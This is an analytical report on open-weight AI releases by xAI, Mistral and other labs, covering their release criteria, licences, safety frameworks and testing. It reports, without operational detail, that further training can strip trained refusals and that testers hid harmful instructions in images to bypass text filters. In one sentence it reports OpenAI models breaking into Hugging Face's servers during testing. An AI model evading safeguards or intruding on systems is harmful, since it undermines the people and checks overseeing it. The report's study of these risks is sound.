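# Open-weight releases by xAI, Mistral and Chinese labs, and the criteria behind them

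## What an open-weight release is and what release criteria contain

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, inspect it, train it further and share the result without the developer's knowledge.

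Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax in China, Mistral in France and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States have all published the weights of strong models. They released many models without saying publicly what capabilities would have led them to withhold the weights. That has begun to change, most visibly on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published tiered criteria for releasing weights.

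### What the developer hands over

A typical release consists of the weights, the code needed to run them, a licence and a model card, which is a short document describing the model and its test results. The developer usually keeps the training data and training code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, avoids calling such models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI, with conditions for studying, using, modifying and sharing a system. Many widely used "open" models don't meet this definition. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), there is still no agreement on how open-source principles apply to weights, because weights are produced by training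 rather than written by a programmer as source code is.

The usual alternative is hosted deployment, in which the developer runs the model on servers it controls and offers access through a website or an API (an interface that other software can call). Users send text and get text back. Many companies do both with the same model. Some arrangements fall in between, such as allowing only vetted researchers to download the model, or letting customers train it further while the provider keeps the weights.

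A licence comes with the download, but it offers limited protection against misuse. Under the common open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, a developer can't forbid particular uses, because the open-source definition rules out discrimination between fields of activity. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences of this kind and 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use. Custom rules are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese users allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. A licence probably restrains a bank or a software company, which has lawyers and a business to protect, but it does very little to stop an anonymous person who means harm.

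### What changes once the weights are public

A developer can't take back weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was soon being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a comparable fault, OpenAI could have done little beyond deleting its own copy. Published models are also hard to repair, because nobody can ensure that every existing copy receives a safety update (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). A mistaken decision to publish weights is therefore permanent.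 This favours waiting, since a developer can still publish a hosted model's weights later.

An open-weight release also leaves out service-level safeguards, which are the prompt and answer filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans that a developer operates on its own servers. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard. This helps honest businesses that want one, but a downloader can leave it off. The developer also cannot see what people do with the downloaded model. If the safety results in a model card come from the hosted version with its filters running, they describe a different product from the one on the downloader's machine.

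Refusals do come with the download, because a model learns to decline certain requests during training and this behavior is stored in the weights. Further training can remove it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models specifically altered to disable safeguards. Researchers have tried to build refusals that resist removal, but in independent testing the best of these failed after only several hundred steps of training meant to remove them. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a user trains a model on harmless data.

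People who misuse a model don't each need the skill to strip its safeguards. One competent team can do it and upload the altered model for everybody else, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai.

Filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data seems to be a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse. Models trained without hazardous biology data have resisted retraining for much longer. However, one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect, and a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use a dangerous document that someone gives it.

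### Frameworks, thresholds and marginal risk

Several large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and responds to severe risks from its models. Most are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, at which the company must add safeguards or forgo some kind of release. A release criterion is narrower in scope. It is a stated condition that a model must meet before its weights go public. A company can have a long framework with no release criterion if the drafters considered only hosted models.

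Tse and colleagues argue that the thresholds for releasing a model's weights should be lower than those for hosting it. On a hosted service, filters and identity checks reduce some of the danger. A published model is available to everyone at once, from casual users to well-funded groups, and the relevant ability is whatever the most capable of them can draw out of it by retraining. An ability that would be tolerable behind an API may therefore be too dangerous in a download. Tse and colleagues don't give a number for how much lower the thresholds should be. They leave that to overall judgment, including a judgment about how well society can absorb the harm.

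The other idea that recurs in release decisions is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report* records broad agreement that this is the right way to evaluate openness, and the appeal is obvious: withholding a model accomplishes little if an equally capable one is a free download away. (Some labs that keep their weights private have marginal-risk clauses of their own, tied to what competitors release.)

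But the baseline changes, because each release joins the existing models that the next developer compares against. A series of small increases in risk can therefore pass every time and still add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. The result also depends heavily on the reference model, the existing model that a developer picks for the comparison. If the reference is a hosted model behind filters and the new model is downloadable, equal test scores don't mean equal risk.

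### What a criterion looks like on paper

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a useful example of release criteria because its wording is so concrete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it in August 2025 from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mostly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The draft is not binding, and METR cautions that it does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

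The chemical and biological tier covers a model that can give non-experts expert-level, interactive guidance and so significantly raise their chances of making or using a weapon that kills more than 100 people. Because no developer can test that directly, METR used Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as reference points, since their developers had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached such a level. Any model with similar scores on the relevant biology benchmarks also counts as being in the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise. A model in this tier "would not be released with openly available weights". The developer could still host it, provided the developer checked the identity of users who wanted the advanced capabilities, monitored use, filtered inputs and outputs, and confirmed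 that thousands of hours of attacks by testers had found no universal way around the safeguards.

That is a real release criterion because it specifies an ability, a way to measure it and a consequence. In doubtful cases, the default is not to publish. Its weakness is the measurement, since benchmark scores are only loosely related to what a person could do in a laboratory.

METR's tier for cyberattacks is less clear about open release. A model enters it by solving, half the time, offensive security problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. The draft then requires security against theft of the weights but doesn't address releasing them openly. It also requires identity checks, monitoring and bans before any external deployment. Nobody can carry these out on a stranger's computer, so the draft seems to rule out open release, but only by implication, and a company under commercial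 pressure might interpret it differently. The promise to "restrict, withdraw, or recall" a model that turns out to be too risky has a similar gap, because a developer can only keep it for a hosted model.

The draft sets a stricter standard for comparing models than most discussions of marginal risk do. A developer may treat a new model as similarly safe to a reference model only if the developer finds no new ways for harm to occur, the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, and no other difference, including how the developer deploys the model, could foreseeably and materially raise the risk. METR also requires the developer to know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. A competitor's hosted model is therefore a poor reference for a model whose weights are published.

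Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access under which most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but still had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, much as approved scientists get access to UK Biobank health data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might fit none of these tiers, and most of the world would not have access to them.

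The proposal leaves government AI safety institutes and outside experts to develop the thresholds, so a developer couldn't have applied it as written. It also depends heavily on approved researchers keeping the weights secure, because a single leaked copy turns a restricted download into an open release. Its main strength is its diagnosis of the problem. Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, while DeepSeek's R1, a free download, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. The proposal acknowledges that those benchmarks don't correspond to Anthropic's risk tests. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that R1 was dangerous, but fairly good evidence that the two companies weren't applying a common standard.

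### Reasons for openness and reasons for a release

Developers usually have reasons to release a model's weights. Researchers need the weights to study the inside of the model. Hospitals and banks can run it on their own machines and keep sensitive data there, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it to their needs. Governments such as France's see open weights as a route to technological sovereignty. Developers also have commercial motives, such as driving down the price of a rival's product or increasing demand for their own services.

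These reasons apply to nearly any capable model, including one that would be dangerous to publish. They explain why a company wants to release weights, but not why releasing these particular weights was safe. Tse and colleagues also say that the benefits of openness do not settle whether a specific frontier model should be released, which is notable because Z.ai itself publishes weights.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines separated the general case for open weights from the case for releasing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The post opens by arguing for putting AI development in many hands, then uses test results to defend the release of Inkling. The company ran its own evaluations, gave early access to four outside organisations, and trained variants that no longer refused harmful requests. Even those variants gave no new help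 with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear tasks compared with existing open models, and the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the post only summarises the results and the argument depends entirely on marginal risk. But it is a claim about a particular model, so it could be shown to be wrong.

### Six questions for every developer

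The developers' documents differ so much in form that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions:

1. Does any document treat publishing weights separately from hosting?
2. What capability would stop publication?
3. Did anyone test the model without service-level safeguards, and again after hostile retraining?
4. Against which reference models did the developer compare it?
5. Who approves the release?
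6. What does the developer publish about the decision?

The question about testing has two parts. Testing the model with the server-side filters switched off shows what an ordinary downloader gets. Hostile retraining shows what a skilled downloader could make the model do, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include it. The question about approval matters more for an open-weight release than for a hosted product, because nobody can reverse the decision afterwards.

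Even a careful developer leaves some of these out. Thinking Machines treated weights separately and did the retraining test, but in its post it does not name the open models it used for comparison, say who approved the release, or give a level of capability that would have stopped publication. The company calls the approach "not a complete release standard" and promises stop conditions later.

Most developers have disclosed far less. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, one per organisation, as of October that year. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on tests under hostile retraining. The documents for Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 contained no mention of such tests or of any staged release, though the companies may have done this work without reporting it.

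## xAI: publishing Grok models after newer ones replace them

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The company's newest name, used in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), is SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it published Grok's weights and all its safety frameworks as xAI. It has released the weights of two generations of Grok and promised those of a third. Musk has said that each model becomes open once its successor is ready. That resembles a release criterion, but xAI has never written it into a safety policy and has followed it only loosely.

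### Grok-1 and Grok 2.5

xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. The model has 314 billion parameters and came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself*, it was a raw base model, meaning that xAI had not fine-tuned it for any particular task. A base model simply continues text. Nobody has trained it to act as an assistant, so it has no trained refusals either, and a person who wanted dangerous answers from Grok-1 had no safeguards to strip out. Grok-1 was also still fairly new. The chatbot had been available for about four months, and xAI announced the next version, Grok-1.5, later in March.

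When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it promised to open Grok 2. Musk's plan was to open each model after completing the next, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*. But Grok 2 stayed closed for another six months, and xAI launched Grok 4 before opening it. On 23 August 2025, Musk wrote that Grok 2.5, "which was our best model last year, is now open source", and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, as Çıtak reported in *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face* (2025).

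The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, uses the model's older name. The weights take up about 500 GB across 42 files, and running them requires eight graphics processors with more than 40 GB of memory each. Most homes don't have that hardware, but a small company could easily rent it. Unlike Grok-1, this model is post-trained, so the download includes any refusals xAI trained into it. The page showed 9,066 downloads in a month, a tiny fraction of the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists the finished model's weights as available, but not the base model's weights or the training code.

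Grok 2.5 has its own licence, which xAI (2025) last revised in November. Research and non-commercial use are free. Commercial users must follow the company's acceptable use policy, in which SpaceXSI forbids, among other things, developing biological or chemical weapons. Nobody may use the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models, and Çıtak noted that the engineer Tim Kellogg complained of "anti-competitive terms" because of this restriction. Another clause disclaims any restriction on the use of outputs, so the licence seems to contradict itself. The licence's limits on use make it doubtful that it counts as open source under EU law.

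xAI can revoke the licence, and a user who breaks its terms must delete every copy, though as with other licences this matters mainly to businesses that operate in public. The licence also makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". In other words, xAI expects downloaders to rebuild the service-level safeguards it runs for its own customers.

### Grok 3 has not appeared

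The six months from August 2025 ended in February 2026. That month a user asked Musk on X about making Grok 3 openly available, and he replied "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). But xAI didn't then release the weights. In July, Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* described the model as still available mainly through proprietary interfaces. That article only summarises a Reddit discussion, so it is weak evidence by itself. However, developers would have quickly noticed a Grok 3 download, and there was no sign of one by early December 2026.

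xAI did publish other things in 2026. In January it released the Grok-powered recommendation algorithm that decides what X users see. In July it opened the code of Grok Build, its coding tool, a day after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to xAI's storage, as the programmer Simon Willison describes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. This was software, not model weights, and it doesn't let anyone run Grok 3 independently of xAI.

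### The reasons given and the missing safety tests

Musk's announcements about weights mostly concern timing. His post about Grok 2.5 gives the model's age and the schedule for the next release, and his February 2026 confirmation was a single word. The closest thing to a reason is the contrast with OpenAI, which Musk has attacked for years for keeping its models closed. In February 2025 the news site Futurism called these attacks hypocritical, because Musk had made four legal filings against OpenAI the year before while xAI kept every model after Grok-1 closed. TechRadar also suggested a commercial motive, that a company can give away its previous model to gain goodwill and free ideas from outside developers while still selling its newest one.

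None of these reasons concerns what harm Grok 2.5 could help someone do, and the release included no test results on this. xAI's model card contains only download instructions, hardware requirements, commands for starting the model and a link to the licence. It has no results on biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, and it doesn't indicate that xAI tested the model with its filters off or after hostile retraining. OpenAI published such retraining tests with gpt-oss in the same month.

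xAI may have run tests that it didn't publish. Its record on hosted models at the time gives little reason to assume so, however. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered the launch of the company's flagship a month earlier. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI now promises detailed model cards, with safety evaluations, for each of its "frontier models". A model that xAI opens because it is no longer at the frontier could fall outside that promise.

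### Four frameworks, none with a condition for weights

The company's first safety framework could not have applied to any of these releases. xAI had signed the voluntary commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, and on 10 February 2025 it published a draft *Risk Management Framework* for "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). Ten months later, a data disclosure attached to another framework (xAI, 2025) dated the start of training to about February 2024 for Grok 2 and about September 2024 for both Grok 3 and Grok 4. The draft therefore left out every existing Grok model and, it seems, the next one.

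The draft came closer than any later version to setting a limit on dangerous knowledge. It listed benchmarks with placeholder ceilings. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, xAI suggested a ceiling of 65% and listed GPT-4's score as 82.2%. On a test of practical virology, the suggested ceiling was 15%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models scored 35.4%. To score that low, a strong new model would probably have to refuse many questions or lack the knowledge to answer them. xAI meant the ceilings as a check on whether its safeguards were adequate. If it had applied them to a model whose refusals had been trained away, they would have been a very strict release criterion, perhaps too strict for any capable Grok to meet.

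xAI planned to publish a revised draft within three months, by 10 May 2025, and missed the deadline by more than three months. The finished framework from xAI (2025) carries the date 20 August, three days before Musk announced Grok 2.5. The table of ceilings had gone. In its place were two numbers that xAI called criteria for "system deployment". One was a limit on dishonesty, discussed below. The other required the system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a private test that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

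The limit on restricted questions measures whether the system answers them, not what the model knows. xAI runs filters that detect these topics in conversations and return a short refusal, so a model with a great deal of dangerous knowledge could pass if its filter worked well. The framework does not require xAI to repeat the test without filters before publishing weights. The drafters almost certainly knew about this issue, because Musk had said earlier in August that xAI would open Grok 2, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

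Some of the wording also became weaker between February and August. In the draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" benchmark scores stayed within the limits. In the finished version, the extent of safeguards "may depend" on the scores, and xAI "may", rather than "would", shut down a dangerous system. One exception became narrower, though. Both versions allow that the benefits of a "type of release" might outweigh a risk shown by a benchmark. The draft's example was a general release of a model with risky cyber abilities, if that helped defenders more than attackers. In August xAI limited the example to release to "certain trusted parties", which would rule out a public download.

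xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 kept both numbers. The company wrote it to comply with California's law on frontier AI, and it adds reviews before deployment and the state's definition of catastrophic risk. By then the weights of Grok 3 were due in about two months. Yet the framework mentions weights only as something to protect: xAI encrypts them, restricts access and monitors its systems to prevent "unauthorized transfer". A separate measure, aimed at outsiders who copy Grok's abilities by collecting its reasoning traces in bulk, is there to prevent the "unauthorized proliferation of advanced AI systems". The company evidently doesn't want others to have uncontrolled copies of a current model. It doesn't explain when a model becomes old enough for that to change.

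The most recent text (xAI, 2026), which took effect on 30 June, follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI much more closely. xAI commits to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it requires evaluation before public release. It has removed both numerical limits and refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of risk without giving the levels that separate them.

The framework alludes faintly to open release. xAI promises to choose safeguards with "the model's release and distribution strategy" in mind, and it lists "downstream modifiers", people who alter a model after its release, among those who can report incidents. xAI may also re-evaluate a model when, among other occasions, the basis for accepting its risks has materially changed. This could be read as a rule for publishing weights, since publication removes the filters on which that acceptance partly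 rested. But re-evaluation is optional, and the framework covers frontier models, which xAI could reasonably argue no longer include Grok 3.

### Which safeguards would work on a downloaded copy

Most of the June framework's safeguards require xAI to control the computer on which Grok runs.

| Safeguard in the June 2026 framework | What happens on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works at first, but further training can remove it |
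| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The downloader writes it or leaves it out |
| Filters for dangerous topics | Absent unless the downloader adds them |
| Fuller functions for trusted users only | Everyone with the weights has all the functions they contain |
| Revoking user accounts | There are no accounts |
| Temporary shutdown | xAI can shut down only its own servers |
| Encrypting weights and restricting access | No use once the weights are public |
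| Watching malware, forums and code sites for misuse | Can reveal misuse but can't stop it |

Refusal training is therefore the only protection in the table that goes with the weights and acts on the user's requests. xAI also says in the framework that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety training. Even if they do, those refusals are no harder to train away than any others.

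Testing before release could help, because xAI could still decide not to publish the weights. The June framework includes red-teaming, in which testers attack the model, and studies of whether the model helps people do harm. But xAI doesn't commit to testing Grok without its filters and system prompt, or after someone has retrained it for harmful use.

### The honesty threshold

xAI's other numerical criterion in the August framework was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that encourages it to lie, and compare the answers.

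The number began as a placeholder, "e.g. <50%", in the February draft. The draft also listed possible limits on a model's attraction to power and its resistance to having its values changed, but only the limit on lying became an actual criterion. Soon after the framework appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned AI. He seems largely right. xAI argued that a tendency to deceive makes loss of control more likely, which is plausible, but lying when a prompt pushes for a lie is quite different from working against one's developers over a long task. Even if MASK were a good test, 50% would be a strange limit.

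xAI did present the criterion as a beginning and said it planned to add others. It repeated the plan in December without having added any, and in June it removed the number. It isn't clear how firmly the company kept to its policy in the meantime, since The Information reported that xAI had broken its own safety policy with a coding model.

The MASK threshold for honesty was never much use for open-weight models. xAI tried to keep Grok honest partly through a system prompt telling it not to deceive, which anyone who downloads the model can delete. The main worry about a published model is also that someone will use it to do harm, and an honest model can still give a dangerous answer. However, the MASK limit was a public number that outsiders could compare with a test result, and the June framework has no such number.

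### Age as an unstated criterion

The releases suggest an informal rule of publishing a model once a newer Grok has replaced it. The sensible safety argument for this is that releasing an old Grok adds little risk beyond what other open models already pose, which was probably true of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* named four Chinese models, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, as leading the open field by then, so an attacker choosing among free models would have had better options. General rankings don't measure danger, and Grok 2.5 might have been unusually good at something harmful, but there is no particular evidence that it was.

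The argument is stronger for Grok 3, which dates from February 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. By that measure, open models passed Grok 3 long ago, and publishing it in December 2026 would probably add very little risk. xAI has kept it closed anyway. If low marginal risk were the company's real criterion, it should have released Grok 3 well before now, so there must be another reason. It could be commercial or legal, or perhaps nobody at the company has made the release a priority.

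Age also fails as a criterion in the cases that matter most. A model's place in the Grok series shows only whether xAI has built a newer one. If xAI took a clear lead over every other developer and replaced its best model three months later, the replaced model could still be more capable than anything available for download. Under the informal rule it would be ready to publish, even though publishing it might add a large risk. The rule would give less protection if xAI progressed faster.

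A rule based on age can't permanently prevent a release either, only delay it, because every model is eventually replaced. Delay has some value, since it gives defenders time to prepare and lets xAI learn from its hosted service how people misuse the model. But xAI has published no such findings with its weights, and the delays have varied from about four months for Grok-1 to at least 21 months for Grok 3. For a proper criterion, xAI would need to name the open models it was comparing with and show that the old Grok was no better than they were at dangerous tasks when all safeguards were removed, in which case the model's age would hardly matter.

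### Answers to the six questions

1. **Does any document treat publishing weights separately from hosting?** The licence for Grok 2.5 does, by making downloaders responsible for safeguards. None of the four frameworks does.
2. **What capability would stop publication?** xAI has named none.
3. **Did anyone test the model without service-level safeguards, and again after hostile retraining?** xAI published no such tests with the Grok 2.5 weights.
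4. **Against which reference models did the developer compare it?** Musk compared Grok 2.5 only with xAI's other models, as its best of the previous year.
5. **Who approves the release?** The frameworks give "risk owners" responsibility for reducing particular risks, but xAI doesn't identify anyone who must agree before it publishes weights. Musk makes the announcements, and may well make the decisions.
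6. **What does the developer publish about the decision?** For Grok 2.5 it published a post on X, a short page of instructions and a licence. For Grok 3 there have been two promises and, apparently, no public explanation of the delay.

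## Mistral: which models it opens and what it says about risk

xAI opens a model after replacing it, but the French company Mistral often publishes its newest and strongest one. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and it has released open weights since its first model later that year. It has also kept some models closed and limited others to research. Those exceptions seem to follow its business interests, not any judgment about danger.

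### The releases from 2023 to 2026

| Model | Released | Parameters | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Research only, unless Mistral sells a licence |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 |
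| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion | Free for most uses, but companies that sell access to the model need a separate licence |

Mistral released the first Mixtral partly through BitTorrent, according to Spokes Wiki's *Mistral AI*. BitTorrent users download copies from one another, so nobody can withdraw the file by deleting it from a single server.

Mistral also published several smaller models in 2026. Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, came out in March. The weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 are available under a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. In August Mistral released Shieldstral, a filter with 3 billion parameters that checks text and images against rules written by whoever deploys it. Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* describes it as the company's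 first open-weight moderation model. Mistral previously offered moderation only as a hosted service.

Mistral's documentation has been thin. For Large 3, the European Open Source AI Index found no information on training data, no technical paper and no datasheet. It describes the model card as mostly about how to run the model, but its link for the card leads to a MiniMax model, so it may have assessed the wrong card. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the method of collecting that model's training data as undisclosed. Mistral promised a detailed technical report for Large 4, but had not yet published it when Cornelißen (2026) described the release in *Mistral Large 4* a day later.

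### A commercial dividing line

Mistral's first Large model, from early 2024, was available only as a hosted service. In May 2024 the company introduced a "non-production" licence, which it used for its coding model Codestral. It released Large 2, Pixtral Large and Ministral 8B under a research licence. Anyone who wants to use these models for a purpose the research licence doesn't authorise must ask Mistral for another licence, which the company can refuse at its sole discretion. In its *Model weights* documentation, Mistral sorts its models by licence and invites readers to buy a commercial licence.

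In October 2024, Mistral published the weights of Ministral 8B for research but kept the smaller Ministral 3B closed. The motive was probably to make money from a model small enough for phones and other devices. A company worried about dangerous capabilities would have opened the 3B model and withheld the 8B, because larger models are generally more capable. A technical obstacle is also unlikely, since a smaller model is easier to distribute and run.

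The licence for Large 4 has a similar commercial purpose. Businesses may use, modify and retrain the model for free and build it into their products. But a company of any size that sells access to the model through an API needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Such companies would compete with Mistral's own hosted service.

Mistral's Large 2 was a fully open release in terms of catastrophic misuse risk, despite its research-only licence, because a licence does little to stop an attacker.

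In one case, Mistral restricted access on grounds of risk. While preparing Large 4, it gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", as Mistral wrote on 6 October 2026. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), that version wasn't part of the public release. The restriction would have been more effective for a hosted model, because a skilled team may be able to retrain the public weights into something similar, depending on how Mistral expanded the capabilities of the partners' version.

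### The case for openness

Customer control has become Mistral's main argument for open weights. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Fortune that customers in regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity", because a supplier can cut off a closed model. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Stock said that nobody can cut off access in this way once a model's weights are public.

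He is right, and this is an advantage for a hospital or a bank. But it also means Mistral can't cut off an attacker.

Mistral makes a closely related argument about European independence. It trained Large 4 in its own European data centres and offers a hosted version that it runs under European law, without relying on other digital providers. Stock also warned that Chinese open models could come under export controls, and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets.

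Mistral makes a more specific argument about cyber defence. Defenders often have to show that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and closed models may refuse because the work resembles an attack. Nolan describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. This shows that defenders can need open weights. It also shows that they already had a usable open model three months before Large 4 came out, so the extra benefit of Large 4 was smaller than the general argument suggests. (It may matter more to organisations that won't run a Chinese model.)

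Mistral's argument that openness allows outside scrutiny is older. In its post on the non-production licence, Mistral (2024) called openness a safeguard for transparency and accountability, and complained that people were using the debate about openness to entrench the dominant companies. Published weights let outsiders test a model in ways that an API doesn't. But when Mistral released Large 3 without its training data, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of "open-washing", because he considers proper compliance testing impossible without that data.

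### Catastrophic risk and the missing framework

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has been sceptical of the more dramatic worries about AI. He told The New York Times in April 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence, and he compared talk of it to religion. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, he argued that the law should regulate products built with AI rather than the underlying models.

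Regulating products works reasonably well for many ordinary harms. If a company sells a hiring tool that discriminates, a regulator can find the company and fine it. But product regulation works badly against someone who downloads a model to attack a power company, because that person has no product to inspect. The developer's decision to publish the weights may then be the last chance to prevent the misuse. If Mistral believed that risk comes only from how models are used, it would have no reason to keep weights private above a certain level of capability.

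Mistral does not appear to have published a frontier safety framework, although it promised one at the 2024 Seoul summit and has signed the EU's code of practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies. It names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere and Microsoft among them, but not Mistral. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also counted twelve. A general web search finds no framework from Mistral. The company may still have one on its legal or trust pages, or may have given one to regulators privately, but a framework this hard to find does little to inform the public about when Mistral would withhold weights.

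### From "not tuned for safety" to built-in refusals

As late as October 2025, Mistral stated in its documentation that its open models "are not tuned for safety". The company said it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes, and it referred anyone who wanted a safer model to a tutorial on adding guardrails. This was unusually candid, and it means that for much of the company's history, people who downloaded its models had to add most of the safety measures themselves.

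Independent tests of the older models gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, graded models on their responses to prompts about hazards such as child exploitation, hate and indiscriminate weapons. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives an overall grade of "Very Good", the second-best of five, for the French-language test. As the title indicates, that version had a filter on its answers, so the grade is weak evidence about an open release.

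The security company Enkrypt AI got much worse results in May 2025 with two models that accept images, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B. Its *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) found them 40 times more likely to produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content than a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The testers hid harmful instructions inside image files, a technique that can get past filters designed for text. Davies (2025) reported that one answer was about modifying the nerve agent VX to degrade more slowly in the environment.

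The factor of 40 is hard to interpret. If the comparison models almost never answered, even a modest rate would be 40 times theirs. An answer about VX can also be alarming without being correct or useful, and Enkrypt AI sells protection against such attacks. Still, one would expect weak refusals from models whose developer said it hadn't tuned them for safety.

For Large 4, by contrast, Mistral wrote in the post releasing the weights that the model has built-in guardrails and refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average. The requests came from three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. On the same requests, Mistral measured refusal rates of 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 87% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

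This is a real change, and it should stop some casual misuse. But about one malicious request in thirty still succeeded, and an attacker can ask again. As Maier points out, the figures don't measure what happens when someone retrains the model to stop refusing. Much less is known about chemical and biological risks. Mistral has promoted Large 4 as a tool for cybersecurity, and its most prominent safety results are also about cybersecurity.

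### Three weeks of testing before Large 4

The release of Large 4 looked more like a staged rollout than Mistral's earlier launches did. The company opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and governments before publishing the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Hosting the model first is sensible because the company can still change its mind about releasing the weights.

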